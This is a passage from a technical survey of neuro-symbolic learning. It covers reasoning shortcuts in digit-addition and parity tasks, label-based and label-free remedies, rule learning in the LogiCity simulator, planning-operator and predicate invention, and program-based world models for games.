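Bortolotti and colleagues trained six systems on MNIST addition, which has no shortcuts of either kind, and on the odd-or-even task with every kind of pair included. Only DeepProbLog received the rule. The learned symbols have no names, so the researchers matched each to a digit as well as possible before scoring. The table gives average F1 scores over five runs.

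| System | Addition: concepts | Addition: rule | Odd or even: labels | Odd or even: concepts | Odd or even: rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (rule given) | 0.99 | – | 0.99 | 0.43 | – |
| Concept bottleneck network | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| The same with probabilistic logic | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
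| The same as an ensemble | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Self-explaining network | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

A concept bottleneck network first predicts concepts, then computes the label from them with a simple layer of weights. Here it had no concept labels to train on. The self-explaining network also learns to reconstruct the image from its concepts.

Most of the systems recovered both the digits and the rule on addition. None did on the odd-or-even task, where the learned rules were no better than chance, which is about 0.5 for a yes-or-no answer.

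The odd-or-even reading would produce the concept score of 0.07. If all five even digits share one symbol, the matching can assign that symbol to only one of them, say 4. Every 4 is then labelled correctly, but only a fifth of the images with that symbol are 4s, which gives an F1 of 0.33. One odd digit gets the same score and the other eight digits get 0, for an average of 0.07. Deep Symbolic Learning did use only two of its ten symbols. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to settle on the simplest solution that fits.

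DeepProbLog did better on concepts, but being given the rule did not ensure that it learned the right ones. The rule covers ten digits, but the network can fit the labels without using all ten. The same happened with CLEVR scenes of two to four simple solids, where the system has to recognise classes such as "a large cube and a large cylinder". All three systems reached 0.99 on the labels. DeepProbLog scored 0.25 on concepts, while the other two scored about 0.2 on concepts and 0.01 on their learned rules.

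In a test on real driving images, where the labels are actions such as "stop" and "turn left", DeepProbLog scored 0.69 on labels and 0.44 on concepts, and a concept bottleneck network scored 0.62 and 0.43. Bortolotti and colleagues see the same trend here, but the evidence is weaker, since a system that gets many labels wrong may have poor concepts because it has not learned the task well.

### Buying the right meaning with labels

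The most direct remedy is to label the concepts, the rule or both. Bortolotti and colleagues tested this on the version of the task without (even, odd) training pairs, using the concept bottleneck network. To teach the rule directly, they fed the true digits into the rule layer and trained it on the correct answers.

| Digit labels | Rule labels | Label F1 on the kinds of pair seen in training | Label F1 on (even, odd) pairs |
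|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| none | all | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| all | none | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| all | all | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A score of 0.01 is far worse than guessing. Every (even, odd) pair has an odd sum, so the network must have answered "even" almost every time.

Surprisingly, rule labels alone changed nothing. A system with the fully correct rule would get these pairs right even if its network distinguished only odd from even. The rule labels therefore cannot have corrected the rule for the symbols that the network used on these pairs. This may be because rule labels, as the paper formally describes them, cover only combinations that occur in the training data.

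With digit labels alone, the network learned to read the digits, but the rule layer still had no examples for a quarter of the 100 possible pairs. With both kinds of label, the system predicted the missing pairs well, but the rule itself scored only 0.69 when tested on the true digits from those pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.27 across runs.

Labelling only a few digits may not help. When Bortolotti and colleagues labelled two of the ten digits in this task, the concept score stayed at 0.07. In their other experiments, the first two digits they labelled were 3 and 4. If they used the same two here, a network could classify every odd digit as 3 and every even digit as 4, match all the concept labels, and still use the shortcut.

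A pre-trained vision model could provide concept labels with less effort, as BLIP does in some of the staged systems described earlier. Bortolotti and colleagues warn that the model's mistakes could cause joint shortcuts of their own.

### Remedies without labels

Reading each object separately takes almost no extra effort, and all the systems in these experiments did it. A network that processed both images of an addition pair at once could read 3 and 5 as 4 and 4, because the sum is still 8. About 5 × 10⁷⁸ such ways of reading the pairs would get every sum right, whereas separate reading leaves only the correct one. In the odd-or-even task, separate reading still leaves the 19.5 million solutions counted above.

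Bortolotti and colleagues also tried three additions to the training loss, each meant to keep the network from merging digits:

- Entropy maximisation rewards the network for using all its symbols about equally often.
- Reconstruction trains a second network to redraw the image from the concepts, which should be impossible if 3 and 5 share a symbol.
- Contrastive learning trains the network to give distorted copies of an image the same reading and different images different ones.

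Entropy maximisation and reconstruction did not help on the odd-or-even task. Contrastive learning kept the digits apart but did not improve the concept or rule scores, and combining all three did no better. This makes sense, because a network can use ten separate symbols and still attach them to the wrong digits. Reconstruction can also fail in this set-up because the network passes on variables for handwriting style. If information about the digit leaks into these variables, the second network can redraw the image without correct concepts.

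An entropy term did help on addition. The concept bottleneck network had a small one by default. Removing it lowered the concept score from 0.99 to 0.74 and the rule score from 1.00 to 0.37, although the label score stayed at 0.98. Addition has no deterministic shortcuts, so the network may have learned a mixed one. The network's rule layer meets the theorem's third assumption only if its weights make every answer nearly certain.

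An ensemble is meant to reveal shortcuts rather than remove them. The method trains several networks that all fit the labels, and when they assign different concepts to the same image, the system can mark the concept as uncertain. In the table above, the ensemble raised the concept score on the odd-or-even task from 0.07 to 0.30 but lowered the rule score from 0.50 to 0.36. On addition, where there was no shortcut to reveal, its label score was 0.76, compared with 0.91 for a single network.

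A single network that gives each concept a separate probability has trouble expressing this kind of doubt. If the label allows a 1 and a 2 in either order, and the network cannot tell which is right, it should give each order a probability of 0.5. With separate probabilities, the best it can do is give 1 and 2 equal weight for both images, which puts a quarter of the probability on two 1s and another quarter on two 2s.

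Another option is to train one network on several tasks that share concepts. If the digit reader also had to support addition, every shortcut in the odd-or-even task would disappear, because addition determines every digit. Bortolotti and colleagues note that it can be very difficult to find enough different tasks that share the same concepts. They also cite a proof by Navita Goyal and colleagues that a concept bottleneck network with a penalty favouring sparse solutions can avoid joint shortcuts altogether. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues still consider it an open problem to design an effective remedy that needs little labelling.

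### Shortcuts as symmetries

The odd-or-even task has many shortcuts because its rule treats all odd digits alike and all even digits alike. If the network read every 1 as a 3 and every 3 as a 1, no label would change. The pedestrian and the red light are interchangeable in the same way. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) trace shortcuts in general to such symmetries in the constraints that rules and labels impose.

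Their simplest example has four kinds of image, which should be read as 0, 1, 2 and 3. The only constraints are that the first and last readings add up to 3, and that the middle two do too. If each kind must get a different digit, the first has four options, which also settles the last. Because the two constraints have no image in common, the middle two can then take the remaining digits in either order. That makes eight readings that satisfy the constraints, seven of them shortcuts.

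Linking all the images through shared constraints does not always rule out unintended readings. Suppose there are three kinds of image and each must be read as one more than the one before, with 0 following 2. The intended reading is 0, 1, 2, but 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 also satisfy the constraints. Swapping any two digits would break a constraint, so checking only for swaps would miss these shortcuts. A single label for one kind of image would remove both.

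Takemura and colleagues mostly assume that every kind of image gets a different symbol. This rules out reading digits as simply odd or even, the shortcut that Deep Symbolic Learning found. On the odd-or-even task, it would reduce the 19.5 million solutions to 2 × 5! × 5! = 28,800. Labels for four of the even digits and four of the odd ones would then determine the labels of the other two digits.

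Assuming that every digit has its own symbol can be enough by itself to rule out wrong readings. In one task, the digits run from 0 to 4 and the training data contain only the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. A network could read 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2, and get every sum right. The first reading gives 2 and 4 the same symbol, and the second gives 1 and 3 the same symbol, so the assumption leaves only the correct reading.

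To check a task for shortcuts before training, Takemura and colleagues write its constraints as an answer set program, exclude the intended reading, and ask the solver for any other. If the solver finds none, the task is free of shortcuts. If it finds one, a repair program picks a concept that the shortcut gets wrong, adds a label for it, and checks again. They tested both programs on eight tasks, including these six:

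| Task | Concepts to read | Shortcuts | Shortcuts if every symbol is different | Labels added by repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of digits 0 to 4, four pairs only | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sums of even or odd digits | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Patterns of simple shapes (Kandinsky) | 8 | over 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| Scenes of simple solids (CLE4EVR) | 8 | over 10,000 | 5,759 | failed |
| Real driving images (BDD-OIA) | 21 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 21 |
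| Synthetic driving images (SDD-OIA) | 21 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | failed |

Each check took about half a second at most, because the solver stopped after 10,000 shortcuts. For the last four tasks, Takemura and colleagues used only two to eight made-up examples as constraints. Real training data would add constraints and could only lower the counts. They also prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete in general. A given shortcut is easy to verify, but no known method can quickly rule out shortcuts in every case. The check also requires explicit rules. If the system learns its rules, the search has to cover every possible rule as well as every reading.

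The two failures are hard to explain. Each round of repair fixes a different concept, so repair should need at most eight rounds for eight concepts and 21 for 21, and Takemura and colleagues allowed 100. The cause may be how they encoded the tasks. Where repair succeeded on the larger tasks, it added one label per concept, which amounts to labelling every concept by hand.

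## How well do systems learn rules by watching or acting?

The earlier sections mostly use separate examples as training data, such as a pair of images with its sum. A system can also learn rules by watching an expert make a long series of decisions, or by making the decisions itself and collecting rewards and penalties. This is harder because each decision affects the situations that follow, so one mistake can lead the system into situations the expert never faced. A penalty also shows that something went wrong, but not which fact the system overlooked.

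### A city whose rules the learner never sees

*LogiCity*, the source of the ambulance rule in the first section, tests both ways of learning in a simulated city. The city is a grid of streets, crossings, houses and shops, where pedestrians and cars follow routes that a path-finding program computes. Users set up a city by supplying the predicates, the rules and the list of agents.

The fullest version has 17 predicates. Eleven describe one agent, for example whether it is a police car, an old person, a reckless driver or a novice. Six describe a pair of agents, for example whether X is about to collide with Y. The 13 rules determine when an agent must stop, slow down or go fast. Here are two of them:

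`Stop(X) :- IsAmbulance(X), RightOf(Y, X), IsOld(Y)`

`Slow(X) :- Not(Stop(X)), IsPolice(X), IsYoung(Y), IsYoung(Z), NextTo(Y, Z)`

Under one rule, an ambulance stops if an old person is to its right. Under another, a police car that does not have to stop slows down if two young people are next to each other. Neither is a real traffic law, so a learner cannot rely on common sense.

At each step, the simulator works out which predicates are true of the agents that each agent can see. A logic solver applies the rules to these facts, and the agents move accordingly. The learner has access to the facts but not the rules.

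The test cities contain combinations of agents that the training cities lack. For instance, the training cities might pair an ambulance with a pedestrian and a police car with a pedestrian, while the test cities pair an ambulance with a police car. A learner that has memorised situations will struggle with the new combinations, but one that has found the rules should not, because the rules refer to properties rather than particular agents.

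### Following a route

In the path-following task, the learner steers one agent along a route of more than 40 steps. Its input is the truth value of every predicate for up to five agents, including its own. On the easy level, seven single-agent predicates and two pair predicates give 7 × 5 + 2 × 25 = 85 yes-or-no facts, and the hard level has 205. The rules on the first three levels cover only stopping, while those on the expert level also cover speed.

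A trajectory counts as a success if the agent breaks no rule and reaches its goal in at most twice as many steps as the oracle, an agent that has the true rules. The learners that watched received 100 of the oracle's trajectories. The learners that acted had 200,000 steps in the training city, with penalties for breaking rules and arriving late, and smaller penalties for stopping or changing speed. The table shows the share of 100 test trajectories that succeeded.

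| Agent | Learned from | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | nothing (has the rules) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Popper | demonstrations | 1.00 | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| MaxSynth | demonstrations | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| HRI | demonstrations | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.08 | conflicting rules |
| Neural Logic Machine | demonstrations | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
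| Ordinary network | demonstrations | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Neural Logic Machine with DQN | rewards | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| DQN | rewards | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Random actions | nothing | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Popper and MaxSynth, the two search-based learners, matched the oracle on the easy level. Popper then ran out of time. The 300-second limit was set to match the other methods' average training time, so a longer search might have found more. But the search gets much larger as rules get longer. The longest of the 13 rules has eight conditions, and the earlier example with ten predicates had 159 million possible bodies of four conditions.

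MaxSynth's failures look like excessive caution. On the medium level, it broke no rules in 67 of the 100 trajectories, but only 25 succeeded. So in at least 42 trajectories it obeyed the rules but arrived too late or not at all. A learned rule that makes the agent stop too often would have this effect.

A deep Q-network (DQN) learns from rewards. It estimates the total reward that will follow each possible action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. After each step, it compares its estimate with the reward it received plus 0.99 times its best estimate for the next situation, and adjusts its weights to reduce the difference. The developers found existing neuro-symbolic methods that learn from rewards too specialised for simpler environments, so they built their own by putting a Neural Logic Machine in front of a DQN. The machine turns the facts into eight new predicates,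 which the DQN uses to estimate the rewards.

The combined agent did better than plain DQN on all four levels. With 100 trajectories, the difference on the medium level (0.47 against 0.42) could be chance, but the difference on the hard level (0.29 against 0.09) is unlikely to be. In one test scene, two pedestrians were crossing an intersection while an ambulance waited at it, a combination missing from the training city. Plain DQN drove on at normal speed, while the combined agent stopped. Still, no learner came close to mastering the expert rules, where the best score was 0.22, from a Neural Logic Machine trained on demonstrations.

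Even the agents without logic benefited from human work, since a person had chosen the predicates. When the developers gave plain DQN an exact map of its surroundings instead of the predicates, its success rate fell from 0.35 to 0.12 on the easy level and from 0.09 to 0.01 on the hard one.

The comparison leaves out trained deductive systems. The oracle is given the correct rules and facts and learns nothing, so the gap between 1.00 and 0.22 shows how much the learners missed, but not how well a system like DeepProbLog would do if it were given the rules and had to learn to recognise a police car.

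### The same city in pictures

LogiCity's second task would suit such a system. The learner receives an image of the city, along with the position, size, direction and priority of each agent, and must predict every agent's action. One network identifies the predicates, and a second, either a Neural Logic Machine or a graph neural network, predicts the actions. The developers trained the networks either with labels for both predicates and actions or with labels for the actions alone. The scores give rare actions more weight.

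On the hard level, with varied training cities, the Neural Logic Machine scored 0.36 with predicate labels and 0.50 without them, and the graph network scored 0.28 with them and 0.54 without. The labels seem to have lowered the scores because the first network learned the predicates badly. It recognised 98% of the cars but only 7% of the police cars and 2% of the novices, and the second network had to reason from these mistakes. Training on actions alone lets the two networks adapt to each other, but nothing ties the symbol "police" to police cars, which makes the shortcuts described in the previous section more likely.

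The developers also tested people and language models on 117 questions about novice and reckless drivers. This time the facts came as correct text, so only the reasoning was difficult. People chose the right action 81% of the time, GPT-4o 59% and GPT-4 40%, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-4o tended to assume that reckless drivers always go fast. It got 80% of the "fast" questions right, compared with 48% for people, but only 32% of the "stop" questions, compared with 83% for people. People had read more examples than the models, which received five. These 2024 results are weak evidence about current models, since later ones were far better than GPT-4o at finding rules in the train puzzles.

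### Learning what actions do

LogiCity's rules prescribe actions. A planner needs rules that predict what an action will change, which planning researchers write as operators. An operator has preconditions, the facts that must be true before the action, and effects, the facts that the action makes true or false. This one describes a robot R grasping a target T:

| Part of the operator | Facts |
|---|---|
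| Preconditions | HandEmpty(R), HandSees(R, T) |
| Becomes true | Holding(R, T) |
| Becomes false | HandEmpty(R), HandSees(R, T) |

A set of operators forms a relational transition model, which predicts the next facts from the current facts and an action. Since the operators contain variables, the model works for any number of objects. A planner can chain operators until the facts that describe the goal are true.

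If the predicates are known, a system can learn the operators from recorded behaviour. An action's effects are the facts that change when the robot performs it, and its preconditions are the facts that were true before every successful use. Suppose the robot grasps one object while standing on a platform and another while standing on the floor, each time with its hand empty and the object in view. Only the empty hand and the visible object are common to both grasps, so they become the preconditions.

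If the robot had always stood on a platform, "on a platform" would have become a precondition too, and the planner would never grasp anything from the floor. This kind of mistake tends to last because an agent that avoids an action never sees the example that would correct the rule.

*OntoAct* (Lee, Kang et al., 2026) tested rule learners on simulated factories, each with one hidden fault that the agent had to find and repair using old maintenance logs. NeSyC, which learns answer set programs and checks its actions against them, repaired nothing in factories of any size, and it never attempted a wrong repair either. In a survival game with altered mechanics, Lee and colleagues traced NeSyC's low scores to learned conditions so strict that the agent kept waiting. The same cause would explain its inactivity in the factories.

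In OntoAct, a language model proposes rules from the logs, and a symbolic checker tests them. A condition known to be false blocks an action, but a missing reading alone does not. In the largest factories, OntoAct repaired 90% of the faults, with an average of 1.6 wrong repairs per factory. The best alternative, which stores its rules as ordinary sentences, repaired 65%, with 17.8 wrong repairs per factory. OntoAct's advantage came mainly from faults where the agent had to combine several logs to find out which machine depends on which. The system starts with a supplied list of equipment types, relations and permitted forms of rule, which limits the rules it can learn.

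### Inventing predicates for a planner

Intersecting facts works only if the predicates cover what matters for the action. *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (2022) starts with a few predicates that can describe goals but are not enough for planning. Bilevel planning chooses a sequence of operators, then finds exact positions and movements to carry it out. The ideal new predicates make this planning fast and successful. Testing each set directly would require training networks and running the planner, so the method uses an estimate that takes less computation.

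Some later systems get candidate predicates from large pre-trained models. In *ExoPredicator* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the candidates, and the system keeps the set that lets the planner find, with little computation, plans like the successful demonstrations. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) includes predicates that a model evaluates directly on images. In *VisualPredicator* (2024), Liang, Kumar and colleagues describe an agent that invents predicates while it acts, and they test it in five simulated robot domains.

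Li, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning*, go further and train a new neural network for each invented predicate. The difficulty is that nobody has labelled when an unknown predicate is true. Their system, IVNTR, obtains the labels from guesses about what each action does:

1. It guesses how every action affects the unknown predicate P. An action can make P true, make it false or leave it unchanged. With four actions there are 3⁴ = 81 possible guesses, including the useless one that nothing ever changes P.
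2. The guess provides labels. If looking at a target makes P true, then P was false before each look and true afterwards.
3. A network trains on these labels to recognise P from raw measurements, such as positions.
4. If the network still makes many errors on demonstrations that it did not train on, the system rejects the guess and uses the errors to choose the next one.

Suppose the guess is that looking at a target and grasping it both make P true. In the demonstrations, the robot grasps right after it looks, so P would have to be both true after looking and false before grasping, at the same moment. No network can fit both labels. The guess that looking makes P true and grasping makes it false avoids this conflict, and it describes HandSees, the predicate in the operator above. IVNTR then selects the predicates that best help the planner and finds the preconditions by intersection.

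Li and colleagues tested IVNTR in six simulated robot domains, with 500 or 2,000 demonstrations each. The test tasks had more objects than the training tasks. In one, the robot had to arrange and climb two platforms, although no training task had more than one. IVNTR solved 77% of the test tasks on average. No other learned method reached 35% in any domain, and most solved almost nothing, because they copied sequences of actions that did not fit the new tasks. An expert-written planner solved 94%. On a real four-legged robot with an arm, IVNTR succeeded in 78% of attempts at one kind of task and 55% at another, compared with 83% and 59% for an expert-written planner.

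Useful predicates do not have to be the ones a person would choose. When Li and colleagues gave the system the correct effects of the human-designed predicates and let it train only the networks, it solved 63% of the new block-packing tasks. It solved 82% when it used the effects it had found itself.

In these experiments, people supplied the object types, the controllers that carry out actions such as grasping, the goal predicates, the predicates that never change during a task, and a function that computes the exact result of each action. They also wrote a complete planner for every domain to generate the demonstrations. The experiments therefore show that a system can recover rules that somebody already had. The method would save work only if the demonstrations came from another source, such as a person steering the robot.

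### Learning the Tower of Hanoi from stacking

In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) compared learned planning rules with π0, an end-to-end network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements (a vision-language-action model). The task was the Tower of Hanoi with blocks, in which a simulated robot arm must rebuild a tower on another platform without putting a larger block on a smaller one.

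The neuro-symbolic system trained on 50 demonstrations of stacking one block, none of which showed the game. It turned them into a graph, with situations as nodes and moves as links, and merged equivalent situations. An answer set solver then inferred predicates and operators from the graph. The system also trained a small network for each operator's movements and an object detector for the camera images. At test time, an ordinary planner worked out the moves.

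| | Neuro-symbolic system | Better of two versions of π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 50 of single stacking moves | 300, half of them complete games |
| Success with three blocks | 95% | 34% |
| Success with four blocks (not in training) | 78% | 0% |

Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* reports that the neuro-symbolic system took 34 minutes to train, whereas π0 took more than a day and a half and used about 100 times as much energy.

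Explicit rules probably don't explain the whole difference. One version of π0 received only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi". The other received correct step-by-step instructions from a planner but could not carry them out, and it too failed every four-block game. Some of the neuro-symbolic system's advantage must therefore come from how it controls the arm. Its networks use the positions of only the relevant objects, measured from the gripper. The task also suits a planner unusually well, because it has few kinds of move and exact rules.

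Nobody wrote down the rules of the game, but people labelled the moves in the graph, and the data recorded which stacking moves were possible. The training data therefore already implied the ban on putting a larger block on a smaller one. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a deductive counterpart, in which the operators are given and a vision-language model only has to infer the initial facts from visual input. With this approach, open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters beat larger models that chose their actions directly from images.

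### World models written as programs

Operators describe a few facts per action, which is too coarse for a video game with moving objects. A program can describe such a game in more detail. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, have a language model write many small Python programs, each covering one regularity. One might state that a player who touches a skull dies, and another that pressing left on a platform gives the player a horizontal speed of −2. The system treats each program as an expert and multiplies their predictions:

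p(next value) ∝ p₁(next value)^θ₁ × p₂(next value)^θ₂ × ...

The sign ∝ means that the results have to be scaled to add up to 1, and θ is the weight of each expert. Suppose the player's next speed can be −2, 0 or 2. The "left" expert gives these values probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. A second expert, which predicts that a player at a wall stands still, gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If the weights are 1 and 2, the products are 0.008, 0.064 and 0.001, and scaling turns them into 0.11, 0.88 and 0.01. Standing still is the most likely because the wall expert has the larger weight. An expert on skulls gives every speed the same probability, so it doesn't change the result.

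The language model writes the programs from short pieces of recorded play. Gradient-based optimisation then finds the program weights that make the recording most probable, and the system deletes programs with low weights. It repeats this as it collects more data from play. It also learns constraints that rule out impossible scenes. On the game Montezuma's Revenge, planning succeeded in five of nine attempts with these constraints and in two without them.

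Piriyakulkij and colleagues gave their agent less than a minute of recorded play and at most 3,000 further steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent collected the key in the first room, and did so again on a rearranged map. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, never scored a point, even after 20 million steps. WorldCoder, an earlier system that writes one program for the whole game, also scored nothing. Its program had fewer than 100 lines and predicted that the player could fly, while the new agent's collection of small programs had over 4,000 lines. In Pong, the new agent beat the other agents that had little training but still lost by about 12 points on average, while PPO won by 17 after 20 million steps.

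The input was a list of objects with their positions and speeds, not raw pixels. The program that extracts these lists was unreliable, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to repair it by hand for each game, so they tested only two.

### Unknown games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games whose players receive no instructions. The player sees a coloured grid of 64 by 64 cells and has to discover what the actions do and what the goal is. Every action counts towards the score, which compares the player's efficiency with that of people, and a perfect score is 100.

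A coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, can play a game by writing a simulator of it. The agent checks the simulator against the moves it has already seen and uses it to test plans without lowering its score. This is induction, because the recorded moves can refute the rules in the program. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (May 2026), such an agent with GPT-5.5 solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58 on average.

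Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), in *Tycho*, then tested whether the explicit simulator helps. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the public games in four ways: without a simulator, with one the playing agent wrote itself, with one it could request from a second agent, and with one that was repaired automatically whenever a prediction failed. Automatic repair produced much more accurate simulators but scored 83, compared with 88 for requesting one. A simulator can reproduce every move so far and still not reveal the goal. In a separate run with the on-request method, Claude Opus 5 completed all 183 levels with 61% fewer actions than the human baseline.

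The newest models score too high for the test to distinguish between methods. Lehmann and colleagues repeated it with two newer models from OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Sol and Astra) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2), and every combination averaged at least 98.7, including those without a simulator. Writing down the rules now mainly saves actions. The GPT-6.2 models needed fewer actions with a simulator, and the Claude models, which do not build a simulator unless the system prompts them, needed fewer with automatic repair. GPT-6.2 Sol reached 100 for about $31, whereas Opus 5 had needed $2,986 less than four months earlier.

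People supplied no rules for any game, but they built the software around the models, including the record of past moves and the tools for testing a simulator, and revised it between runs in response to limited feedback. The choice of games therefore matters. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that the developers of ARC-AGI-3 describe the 25 public games as an easier demonstration set and keep other games private to test whether an agent's abilities generalise.

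## How much must a person still write by hand?

The game-playing agents in the previous section received no rules, but people had built and revised the software around them. Every other system described so far also depends on something a person wrote or labelled. People name the concepts and predicates, and they write the rules or set the language bias that limits which rules a learner may consider. They also label concepts in images, or supply answers and demonstrations for training.

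The table shows who does this work for ten systems. A dash means that the system does not need that input.

| System | Predicates and concepts | Rules | Limits on the rules | Concept labels | Other training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | a person names them | a person writes them | – | – | 30,000 pairs of images with their sums |
| DomiKnowS | a person draws a graph of them | a person writes constraints | – | optional | pairs of images with their sums |
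| Popper | a person names them | learned | a list of predicates for head and body | facts must already be symbols | a few labelled examples |
| ∂ILP | a person names them | learned | a template for each rule | facts are symbols or come from a trained network | labelled examples |
| FFNSL | a person names them | learned | an ASP template | labelled images | labelled answers |
| NSIL | a person names them | learned | an ASP template | – | 24,000 pairs of images with answers |
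| MetaAbd | a person names them, including addition | learned | metarules | – (one per digit helps) | 3,000 sequences with their sum or product |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | a person sets the maximum number of symbols | learned as a table | the pattern of repetition, for sequences | – | labelled answers |
| IVNTR | a person names some, the system invents others | learned | object types and ready-made controllers | – | 500 or 2,000 demonstrations |
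| ILP-CoT | a language model suggests them | learned | a language model suggests their form | – | labelled images |

Almost every system that learns its rules needs a person to limit the search. Deep Symbolic Learning needs the least human input, but a single learned table is useless outside its own task. ILP-CoT uses a language model for much of the work, which introduces the model's mistakes about the images.

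### The same task in three frameworks

Sinha and colleagues programmed the same tasks in DeepProbLog, Scallop and DomiKnowS. For MNIST addition, a DeepProbLog user writes the neural predicate and the addition rule shown earlier. A Scallop user writes much the same rule as text inside a Python program. A DomiKnowS user first builds a graph of four concepts (image, digit, pair of images and sum), then writes constraints requiring that each image shows exactly one digit, each pair has exactly one sum, and the digits are one of the pairs that give that sum.

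These rules are short, and much of the remaining work is handling data. DeepProbLog users must write their own code to turn raw data into logical queries. Sinha and colleagues call this the main challenge in a small task about who works where. Scallop avoids this step by taking the network's outputs directly. DomiKnowS includes components that read data and attach it to concepts. Sinha and colleagues think such low-level work discourages developers from using neuro-symbolic methods at all.

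The amount of writing can also grow with the number of possible questions. In another task, the system receives two lists of numbers and a question that combines a property of each list with a relation between them. With two options for each part, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible questions. The DeepProbLog program has a separate rule for each of the eight, and the DomiKnowS graph must also contain all of them. Scallop needs only one general rule, but the user has to connect it to the right network outputs by hand.

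Even a short rule can go wrong. In a third task, the system has to decide whether a picture contains a red shape above a blue circle. The Scallop rule is:

`ans() :- red(i), blue(j), circle(j), above(i, j)`

The DeepProbLog rule, as Sinha and colleagues print it, ends with the condition `relation(Image,O1,O2,R)`, which has a variable R where one would expect "above". Unless another part of the program fixes R, a red shape below the blue circle would also satisfy the rule.

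Anyone who wants to try several frameworks currently has to rewrite the knowledge for each one. *A Roadmap Towards Practical Applications of Neurosymbolic Learning and Reasoning* (Thanapalasingam, ten Teije and van Harmelen) reports on a November 2025 seminar where researchers presented ULLER, a Python-based language meant to solve this problem. Users write the constraints once and can then run them in different systems with few changes. ULLER is still in development, and an earlier framework, Pylon, never gained many users.

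### When there is no rule to write down

The rules of addition are easy to write down because they are already exact. Rader and Russo warn that in other areas, background knowledge takes a lot of work to put into formal language and is sometimes impossible to obtain.

A chest X-ray task used by Bortolotti and colleagues shows how people work around the difficulty of writing rules by hand. Each X-ray can have up to four findings, such as a fracture or a collapsed lung. The rule counts the findings, so none means healthy, one means a green code, and four mean a red code. It is easy to write because it treats a fracture and a collapsed lung as equally serious. A doctor would presumably weigh them differently, and that judgement would be much harder to express in logic.

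The other task uses real driving images. Its rule requires the car to stop if there is a red light, a traffic sign, a car, a person, a rider or another obstacle. Taken literally, the rule would make the car stop for a speed limit sign. It makes sense only if the people who labelled the images left out signs that were not a reason to stop. In that case, part of the knowledge about driving is in the labels rather than the rule.

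Another option is to write down only what is certain. One working group at the seminar argued that "a little logic goes a long way", and that simple constraints are often enough to improve learning. A second group, on robotics, observed that adding only the constraints a system is likely to break works better than imposing all of them. Thanapalasingam and colleagues therefore want benchmarks to include incomplete sets of rules, which MNIST addition does not. These are experts' opinions from discussions, but the results for semantic loss are consistent with them. When labels were scarce, the single rule that every image belongs to one class greatly improved accuracy.

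Some deductive methods handle incomplete rules better than others. A penalty such as semantic loss can enforce whatever rules exist while the network learns the rest from the labels. DeepProbLog derives its answer through the rules, so if no rule leads to the correct answer, that answer gets probability 0.

### A template that nearly contains the answer

Inductive systems do not need to be given the rule, but some need a lot of information about it. Rader and Russo print a typical ASP template for MNIST addition, adapted from NSIL. The learner must find a definition of the predicate `solution`, which links two digits to an answer.

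| Line of the template | What it does |
|---|---|
| `num(0..18).` | Limits answers to the numbers from 0 to 18. |
| `digit_type(0..9).` | Limits digits to the numbers from 0 to 9. |
| `result(Y) :- digit(1,X0), digit(2,X1), solution(X0,X1,Y).` | Makes the result for two images the number that `solution` gives for their digits. |
| `:- digit(1,X0), digit(2,X1), result(Y1), result(Y2), Y1 != Y2.` | Forbids two different results for the same pair. In ASP, a rule without a head means that its conditions must never all hold. |
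| `#modeh(solution(var(digit_type),var(digit_type),var(num))).` | Requires the learned rule to have `solution` as its head, with two digits and a number. |
| `#modeb(var(num) = var(digit_type)).` | Allows the condition that the number equals a digit. |
| `#modeb(var(num) = var(digit_type) + var(digit_type)).` | Allows the condition that the number equals the sum of two digits. |
| `#maxv(3).` | Allows at most three variables in a rule. |
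| `#bias("penalty(1, head(X)) :- in_head(X).").` | Charges one point for the head of a rule. |
| `#bias("penalty(1, body(X)) :- in_body(X).").` | Charges one point for each condition, so that shorter rules cost less. |

The last two lines of the code penalize the length of the rule, although Rader and Russo describe them as a penalty for examples that the rule fails to cover. The penalties for uncovered examples are attached to the examples.

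The rule to be found is:

`solution(X0, X1, Y) :- Y = X0 + X1`

The template leaves little to learn. If the head contains two separate digits and the body has one condition, only five rules are possible: the answer is the first digit, the second digit, twice the first, twice the second, or the sum of both. Only the sum of both digits can give an odd number above 9, such as 11, so the labels alone are enough to identify the rule.

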